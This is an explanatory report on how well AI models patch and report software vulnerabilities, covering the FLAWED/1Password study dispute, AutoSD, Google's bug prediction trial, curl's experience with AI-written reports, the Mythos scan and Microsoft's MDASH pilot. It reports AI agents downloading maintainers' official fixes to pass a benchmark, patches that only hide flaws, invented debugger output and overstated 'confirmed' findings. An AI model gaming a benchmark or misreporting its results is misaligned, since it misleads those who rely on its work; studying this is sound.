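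The researchers describe a patch that merely hides the flaw as "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it makes the problem look solved. That seems too strong when the patch blocks an exploit that attackers are already using, but their concern is a good reason to keep the bug report open.

Maintainers' tests can also reject good patches. In one case, an agent wrote a correct fix, but the benchmark counted it as a failure because the agent's own test clashed with the maintainers' test file. Another agent's patch passed, but the agent had downloaded the maintainers' fix within its first four actions. It reported that its patch took the same approach and cited the page. This explanation was accurate, and it was useful because it revealed that the passing patch was no evidence that the agent could repair code.

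### The dispute over 1Password's study

The most disputed figures come from FLAWED, in which Mierczuk and colleagues had two frontier models patch six serious vulnerabilities for 1Password, the password manager company. They chose vulnerabilities disclosed between late March and mid-May 2026, too recent for the fixes to be in the models' training data. The official fixes all involved several files, functions or code paths. Hoodlet, a member of the team, said in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that they also wanted flaws that defenders would rush to fix, perhaps with a language model.

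GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made 6,480 attempts to patch vulnerabilities, using prompts of varying accuracy. The team excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official fix. The table combines the results in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) with the more detailed breakdown in TechRadar's *Shock horror*.

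| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and preserved the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Fixed it but added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Left it unresolved | 49.3% |
| Left it unresolved and added a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

The last three rows together are the 53.9% of patches that, according to 1Password, left the vulnerability unresolved, added a new one, or both. Even in the first two rows, more than a third of the patches were fragile. For a flaw in Spring AI, for example, the models often escaped selected characters in user input, which marks them as plain text, before the input reached an unsafe evaluator. A robust fix would replace the evaluator, because an attacker may find a different input that gets through.

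In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a critical review. According to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, the company objected that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. It also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit, after excluding those that appeared to use the official fix.

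Both figures can be right, because the 86% counts patches that stop one exploit and the 26% counts patches that close every known route and leave the program's behaviour intact. Wheeler notes that the review itself calls 86% far too generous as a measure of repair. By 1Password's grading, 48% of patches fixed the original vulnerability, so about 22 of the 60 percentage points between the two figures come from patches that fixed it but caused other damage. The rest could come from patches that left another route open, errors in grading, or the choice of patches, since 3,067 is about half of 6,080.

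The objection about testing is serious. In the Northwestern study, telling the agent how to build and test the code raised its success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 points, according to Pogorelec. A study that forbids testing in some prompts will therefore underestimate what a well-run agent can do.

It is less clear how much the misleading prompts mattered. 1Password reports 31% clean fixes when the models received only correct guidance, and 15% when the guidance was wrong about the root cause or the fix. On those figures, removing the bad guidance would raise the average by only five points. But flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique of the original paper, quotes success rates of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The 31% and 65.0% may refer to different groups of prompts or different definitions of success. Both sets of figures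 suggest that a wrong explanation of a vulnerability makes a successful fix much less likely when another model uses it to write the patch.

The grading was also unreliable. The two models graded their own and each other's patches, and flyingpenguin points out that their grades matched the team's human review only 65.9% of the time. For Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, the graders used the maintainers' first fix as the reference answer. That fix contained a small error, which the maintainers corrected in their next change. Of 783 patches for this flaw, 248 reproduced the error, and the graders caught it in 24 of them. If they accepted the other 224 as clean, correcting those grades would lower the overall rate from 26% to about 22%.

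The maintainers' error also shows that people don't always fix such vulnerabilities cleanly on the first attempt. FLAWED had no human comparison group, so its results can't show whether the models did worse than people would have.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on an initiative to repair open-source software, and the FLAWED paper criticises two of the initiative's patches. The initiative covered 19 projects in its first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Former Trail of Bits employees wrote FLAWED, as Hussain (2026) points out in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*. Hussain, who also used to work there, faults the paper for claiming there was very little earlier research while leaving out AutoPatchBench. PatchBench provides better evidence on how often agents succeed, because it judges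 patches by running them instead of asking a language model to grade them.

FLAWED is more convincing about the effort of reviewing patches. An attempt cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8. If a quarter of attempts succeed, a clean patch costs roughly $10, but someone still has to work out which patch is clean. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that a person who understands the code well enough to judge a patch could often have written a good one.

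### AutoSD: explanations built from experiments

Running code can also produce the explanation. In *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, Kang, Chen, Yoo and Lou built AutoSD, which has a language model investigate a bug step by step before writing a patch. They tested it on Python and Java, but for `read_name` the steps might be:

- **Hypothesis:** `len` can exceed the size of `name`.
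- **Prediction:** when the failing test reaches `memcpy`, `len` is above 64.
- **Experiment:** stop the program at that line and print `len`.
- **Observation:** 200.
- **Conclusion:** the observation supports the hypothesis.

In AutoSD, the language model writes every step except the observation, which comes from a debugger. An experiment can also edit the code and rerun the failing test. AutoSD repeats the steps up to three times, discards rejected hypotheses and writes a patch. The developer can read the whole record, including those hypotheses.

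The experiments did not clearly improve repair. Using the ChatGPT of the time, AutoSD correctly repaired 187 of 200 small Python programs, compared with 177 when the same model wrote patches directly. On two sets of real Java bugs, AutoSD repaired 76 and 113, compared with 87 and 110 for direct patching.

A further test of AutoSD showed that the observations influenced the patches. When the model invented the debugger's output, the share of attempts that passed the tests fell from 73% to 63%. AutoSD can signal that it has gathered enough information. With real output, attempts in which it did so were 12.4 percentage points more likely to pass, but with invented output they were 11 points less likely. This is better evidence of faithfulness than most written explanations have, although it doesn't show that any particular hypothesis led to the patch that followed.

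A true observation can still support a wrong conclusion. If AutoSD tried the line `if (len == 200) return -1;` as an experiment, the failing test would pass, and the model could wrongly conclude that it had found the cause. The agents in PatchBench could also compile the program and run the exploit as they worked, but even the best agent failed two-fifths of the tasks. Their experiments may have shown only whether the supplied exploit still worked.

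A more demanding experiment would test what the explanation predicts about other inputs. If `read_name` overflows because nothing compares `len` with 64, a complete packet with a 64-byte name should cause no memory error in the function, and one with a 65-byte name should cause an overflow. If the cause were instead a missing zero byte at the end of the name, adding that byte should prevent the overflow, which a developer could disprove in a single run. Correct predictions wouldn't prove the explanation, but they would rule out many plausible alternatives.

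### Judging patches with AutoSD's explanations

An experiment with 14 students and six professional developers tested whether AutoSD's records help people judge patches. Each person judged six of 12 patches, three with the explanation and three without. All the patches passed the test that had originally failed, but some were wrong, so participants could not rely on that test alone.

Explanations made little difference to how long people took to judge the patches. People judged seven of the 12 patches more accurately with explanations and two less accurately. Five of those seven were among the six patches for real-world bugs. But only about five people judged each patch with an explanation and five without, so a single answer could change a patch's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. If explanations had no effect, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the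 time.

For one of the patches where accuracy fell, the participants who answered wrongly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. For the other, the explanation made participants more cautious, and they said they needed more information.

Participants' opinions of an explanation did not always match its effect on their accuracy. Only 16% liked the explanation of one incorrect patch, although people judged that patch more accurately when they had it. In comparison, 75% liked the explanation of a patch that converted some text to lower case. That change looked arbitrary until the debugger showed that the program had received the word "Chunked" with a capital letter.

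More than 90% of the students said that real execution results increased their trust in the explanations, but only one of the six professionals was satisfied. The professionals wanted the explanations to refer to specifications or business rules, and said that otherwise they had to check each explanation rigorously and still gained little from it. A debugger can show that `len` is 200, but whether `read_name` should reject a 200-byte name or make room for it depends on what the software is supposed to do.

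## What happens when these systems are used?

In experiments, developers have about an hour to judge a handful of findings, while at work new findings arrive continually and someone has to fix the real ones. Some companies and open-source projects have published records of how their developers handled them. These records seldom isolate the effect of an explanation, because the models, the people sending reports and the rules for handling reports often change at the same time.

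### Flags without a remedy at Google

Google has tried defect prediction on its own developers. In *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013) first showed volunteers the output of two algorithms, FixCache and the Rahman algorithm, then deployed one across the company. According to a summary of the same title on It Will Never Work in Theory (2013), FixCache keeps a list of files it predicts to be bug-prone, while the Rahman algorithm ranks files by how many closed bugs they have had. The volunteers saw two versions of FixCache, one that favoured newer files and one that favoured older ones.

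The deployed algorithm, time-weighted risk (TWR), was based on the Rahman algorithm but gave more weight to recent fixes. It flagged risky files during code review, but Lewis and colleagues found "no identifiable change in developer behavior".

Such a flag means that developers have fixed many bugs in the file, some of them recently. This explanation is simple, faithful and true, but developers can't act on it. They can't change the file's history, and fixing another bug in it raises the score.

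The predictions may have been reasonable. Boyter (2015) quotes one of the paper's researchers recalling that the Rahman algorithm "did pretty well in developer reviews at finding bad code". If developers already knew which files were bad, they learned nothing new from the flags, and a better explanation might not have helped either. Google had no comparison group that received more useful reasons, so we can't tell from the trial whether the problem was redundant flags or poor explanations.

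The same researcher thought bug prediction would be more useful in automated tools, for example to run the tests most likely to fail first. Developers don't have to be convinced by a prediction that is only used to reorder tests. Meta uses its risk score partly in this way, since the score also determines which changes can skip human review.

### Invented reports at curl

The curl project has published an unusually detailed record of what happens when strangers send in vulnerability reports written by language models. Such a report is mostly an explanation of a fault and how an attacker could exploit it, often with evidence, and the maintainers have to decide whether to believe it.

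From April 2019, curl paid rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities. The programme found 87 and cost over $100,000. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, reported that more than 15% of submissions used to be real vulnerabilities, but that fewer than 5% were from the start of 2025. His *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", meaning junk that a language model had obviously written. He suspected that AI had also misled the people who sent many of the others.

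Stenberg examined one of the invented reports in his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The report attributed a crash that never happened to a function that did not exist, and its debugger session and register contents were made up. Debugger output made AutoSD's explanations more credible because the software itself had recorded it, but output that a stranger pastes into a report remains unverified until someone reruns the program.

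Checking each report took three or four people, usually for about half an hour each but sometimes for as long as three hours, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. When one report in 20 was real, the security team spent 30 to 240 person-hours for every vulnerability it confirmed. Most of its members did not work on curl full time, and some might have had only three hours a week for it.

Some AI-assisted reports were useful even then. In September 2025 a researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent curl more than 200 potential problems that he had found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. The maintainers merged about 50 fixes. Many of the other findings were too minor to bother with, and some were false. One fix corrected a comment that described an argument as optional, although the code would crash without it. Stenberg noted that an outdated comment can also mislead these tools, as the one beside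 `cache_remove` in `evict_entry` did.

curl's bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg hoped that without money, people would have less reason to send made-up reports. But HackerOne, which hosted the programme, found no meaningful rise in reports to other open-source programmes that paid rewards, including those of Ruby, Node and Rails, so money alone can't explain curl's problem.

### Better reports, and more of them

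The reports improved within weeks. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that 15–16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities and that junk was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, and nearly all were written with AI.

The end of the bounty is only one possible cause of the change. Language models improved over the same period, and curl moved its reporting to GitHub in February and back to HackerOne in March. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. His poll was informal, but it suggests that better models were a major cause.

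Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported in March that other maintainers were receiving large numbers of AI-written reports that lacked specific details, from people who often couldn't answer follow-up questions. In May, Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) still described junk reports as a widespread problem. A sender who doesn't understand a report can't correct it, so maintainers have only the model's explanation to work with.

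The typical error in reports to curl had changed. *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* records seven reports in one week, one of which identified a vulnerability. Stenberg described the quality of the reports as high, but many recent ones concerned ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

### The Mythos scan

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws to release publicly at first. Someone with access used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code, and Stenberg received the results on 6 May. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the results included five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". curl's security team checked them for several hours and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability.

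Three of the others were false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already covers. Other programs use curl as a library, and the documentation tells their programmers how to call it safely. Suppose the documentation for `read_name` required callers to reject packets with names longer than 64 bytes. A report that a longer name overflows the array would be right about the function, but the vulnerability would be in any caller that broke the rule. The maintainers classified the remaining finding as "just a bug".

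The word "confirmed" was too strong for the method used. According to the notes that accompanied the scan, Mythos checked each candidate by inspecting the source code again. A second reading can catch a misread line, but it can't show whether curl's developers regard the behaviour as a security problem.

One acceptance out of five is weak evidence about Mythos in general, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 72%. Curl was also a hard target, because the easier flaws were gone after earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the preceding eight to ten months. The same scan produced about twenty findings that Mythos itself classified as ordinary bugs. Stenberg thought these were very well explained, and hardly any were false. So Mythos was much better at describing faults in curl than at identifying which of them mattered for security.

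### Forty-five reports in one email

A larger batch in November followed the same pattern. Anthropic's OSS Scanner is a service that searches for vulnerabilities in open-source projects that request it. It sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single automated email, with programs to reproduce them and, in many cases, patches (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The scanner rated one as medium severity and the rest as low.

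| Maintainers' verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The maintainers agreed that there was something to fix in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but accepted only 11% as vulnerabilities. The completely wrong report described correct code in curl as vulnerable. A maintainer who trusted its explanation and applied its patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

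The 11% isn't directly comparable with April's 15–16% because, as Stenberg acknowledges, the team now dismisses far-fetched scenarios as ordinary bugs more readily. An overloaded team has an incentive to do so, but some unlikely attacks are possible. In October curl fixed a use-after-free that a malicious server could trigger during an HTTP/2 upload. According to The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026), a proof of concept ran code on the victim's machine, though only under strict conditions.

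Outsiders can now check the curl team's judgement. The team labels each public report, and one label is for claimed vulnerabilities that it considers mere bugs. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), Stenberg invites readers to comment and promises to reassess a report if someone makes a convincing case.

### Why a working reproducer is not enough

By October 2026, curl had received hundreds of AI-assisted reports in a few months. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg said they were typically accurate and that invented ones had been "practically gone" since the spring. The reports often included a good reproducer or proof of concept, which used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting.

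A reproducer proves that the fault exists, but not that an attacker could gain anything from it. Suppose `read_name` read its data from a settings file that only the program's owner could edit, instead of from a network packet. A long name would still overflow the array, and a reproducer would show this. But only someone who already controlled the program could exploit the flaw. To decide whether a fault is a vulnerability, a reviewer has to know who supplies the input and what that person could already do without the fault.

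In his October slides, Stenberg describes AI tools as "Still weak at understanding security context". He thinks human reporters also struggle to distinguish bugs from vulnerabilities and to rate their severity.

Stenberg also complains that reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves. He prefers those in which a person first explains the problem in a short paragraph. Users of DeepVulGuard and the early versions of SAFE also complained about length. Curl has responded by asking people, in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, to explain issues briefly "in your own human voice" and not to paste in massive AI-generated explanations. The rule probably also helps curl check whether senders understand their reports. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg suspects that some people who submit code changes paste in a model's explanation because they don't understand what their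 agent produced.

### What it costs to check a report

Better reports can take longer to handle. Maintainers can reject an invented report once they find that the function doesn't exist, but they have to investigate a plausible one fully. According to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), an assessment took between a few hours and several days and usually involved several people. In the October slides, the figure is still "Hours to days per issue", though the repair itself is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

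The number of reports has grown too. Curl received two or three a week for much of 2025, more than one a day by mid-2026 and about ten a day during one bad week in October. The project stopped handling low- and medium-severity reports in private on 26 October, which lets volunteers outside the security team help (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity.

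Publishing an unfixed vulnerability may give attackers only a small head start. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues that attackers can find the same flaws with their own language models. Valsorda thinks the bottleneck is now working out which findings are real. On this view, a report from someone the maintainers don't already trust is worth little more than the output of a model they could run themselves.

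Reviewing the findings of an AI scan can cost far more than the scan itself. In his slides, Stenberg quotes a calculation by the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and curl's experience suggests that it is too low for findings that look credible.

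Vague explanations add to the work of reviewing alerts. Some reports hedge about whether anyone could exploit a flaw. CyberScoop reports that Bourzikas of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, considers this bias reasonable in a tool for exploring code but "ruinous" in a queue of alerts, because a person has to follow up every speculative finding.

Fixes also lag far behind discoveries. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, led to thousands of reports. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixed vulnerabilities after seven months, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

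### Filtering before reporting

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried to take over some of this work in a pilot called Codename MDASH. The system uses teams of AI agents to find flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*). According to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports, which the companies sent privately to six open-source projects.

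A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), gives the steps:

1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code.
2. GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates.
3. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a specific fix.
4. The maintainers received a private report.

The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. By 15 November their maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities, and 14 of the fixes were in official releases.

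If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than 5% of the raw findings became reports. Some of the discarded findings were duplicates of real ones, so this percentage doesn't measure the model's accuracy. Maintainers fixed 56% of the reports, but the other 44% aren't necessarily wrong, since maintainers may not have reached them yet. The 56% also isn't comparable with curl's 11%, because maintainers fix ordinary bugs too.

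The companies are describing their own work, and Microsoft announced a new version of its security model at the same time. They chose projects that GitHub already funds, and the pilot had no comparison group. An ImageMagick maintainer said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report, and that reports with verified recommendations made this work much more efficient. But unlike ordinary reports, the MDASH reports were sent after people had confirmed the problem, removed duplicates and proposed a fix, so the explanation may not be why the work became more efficient.

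The human checks took about two days per project. That is roughly an hour for each report sent if one person worked for two working days, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers spent two days on each project. Microsoft paid for that time, but a Netty maintainer pointed out that fixing the flaws still depends entirely on the maintainers' limited time.
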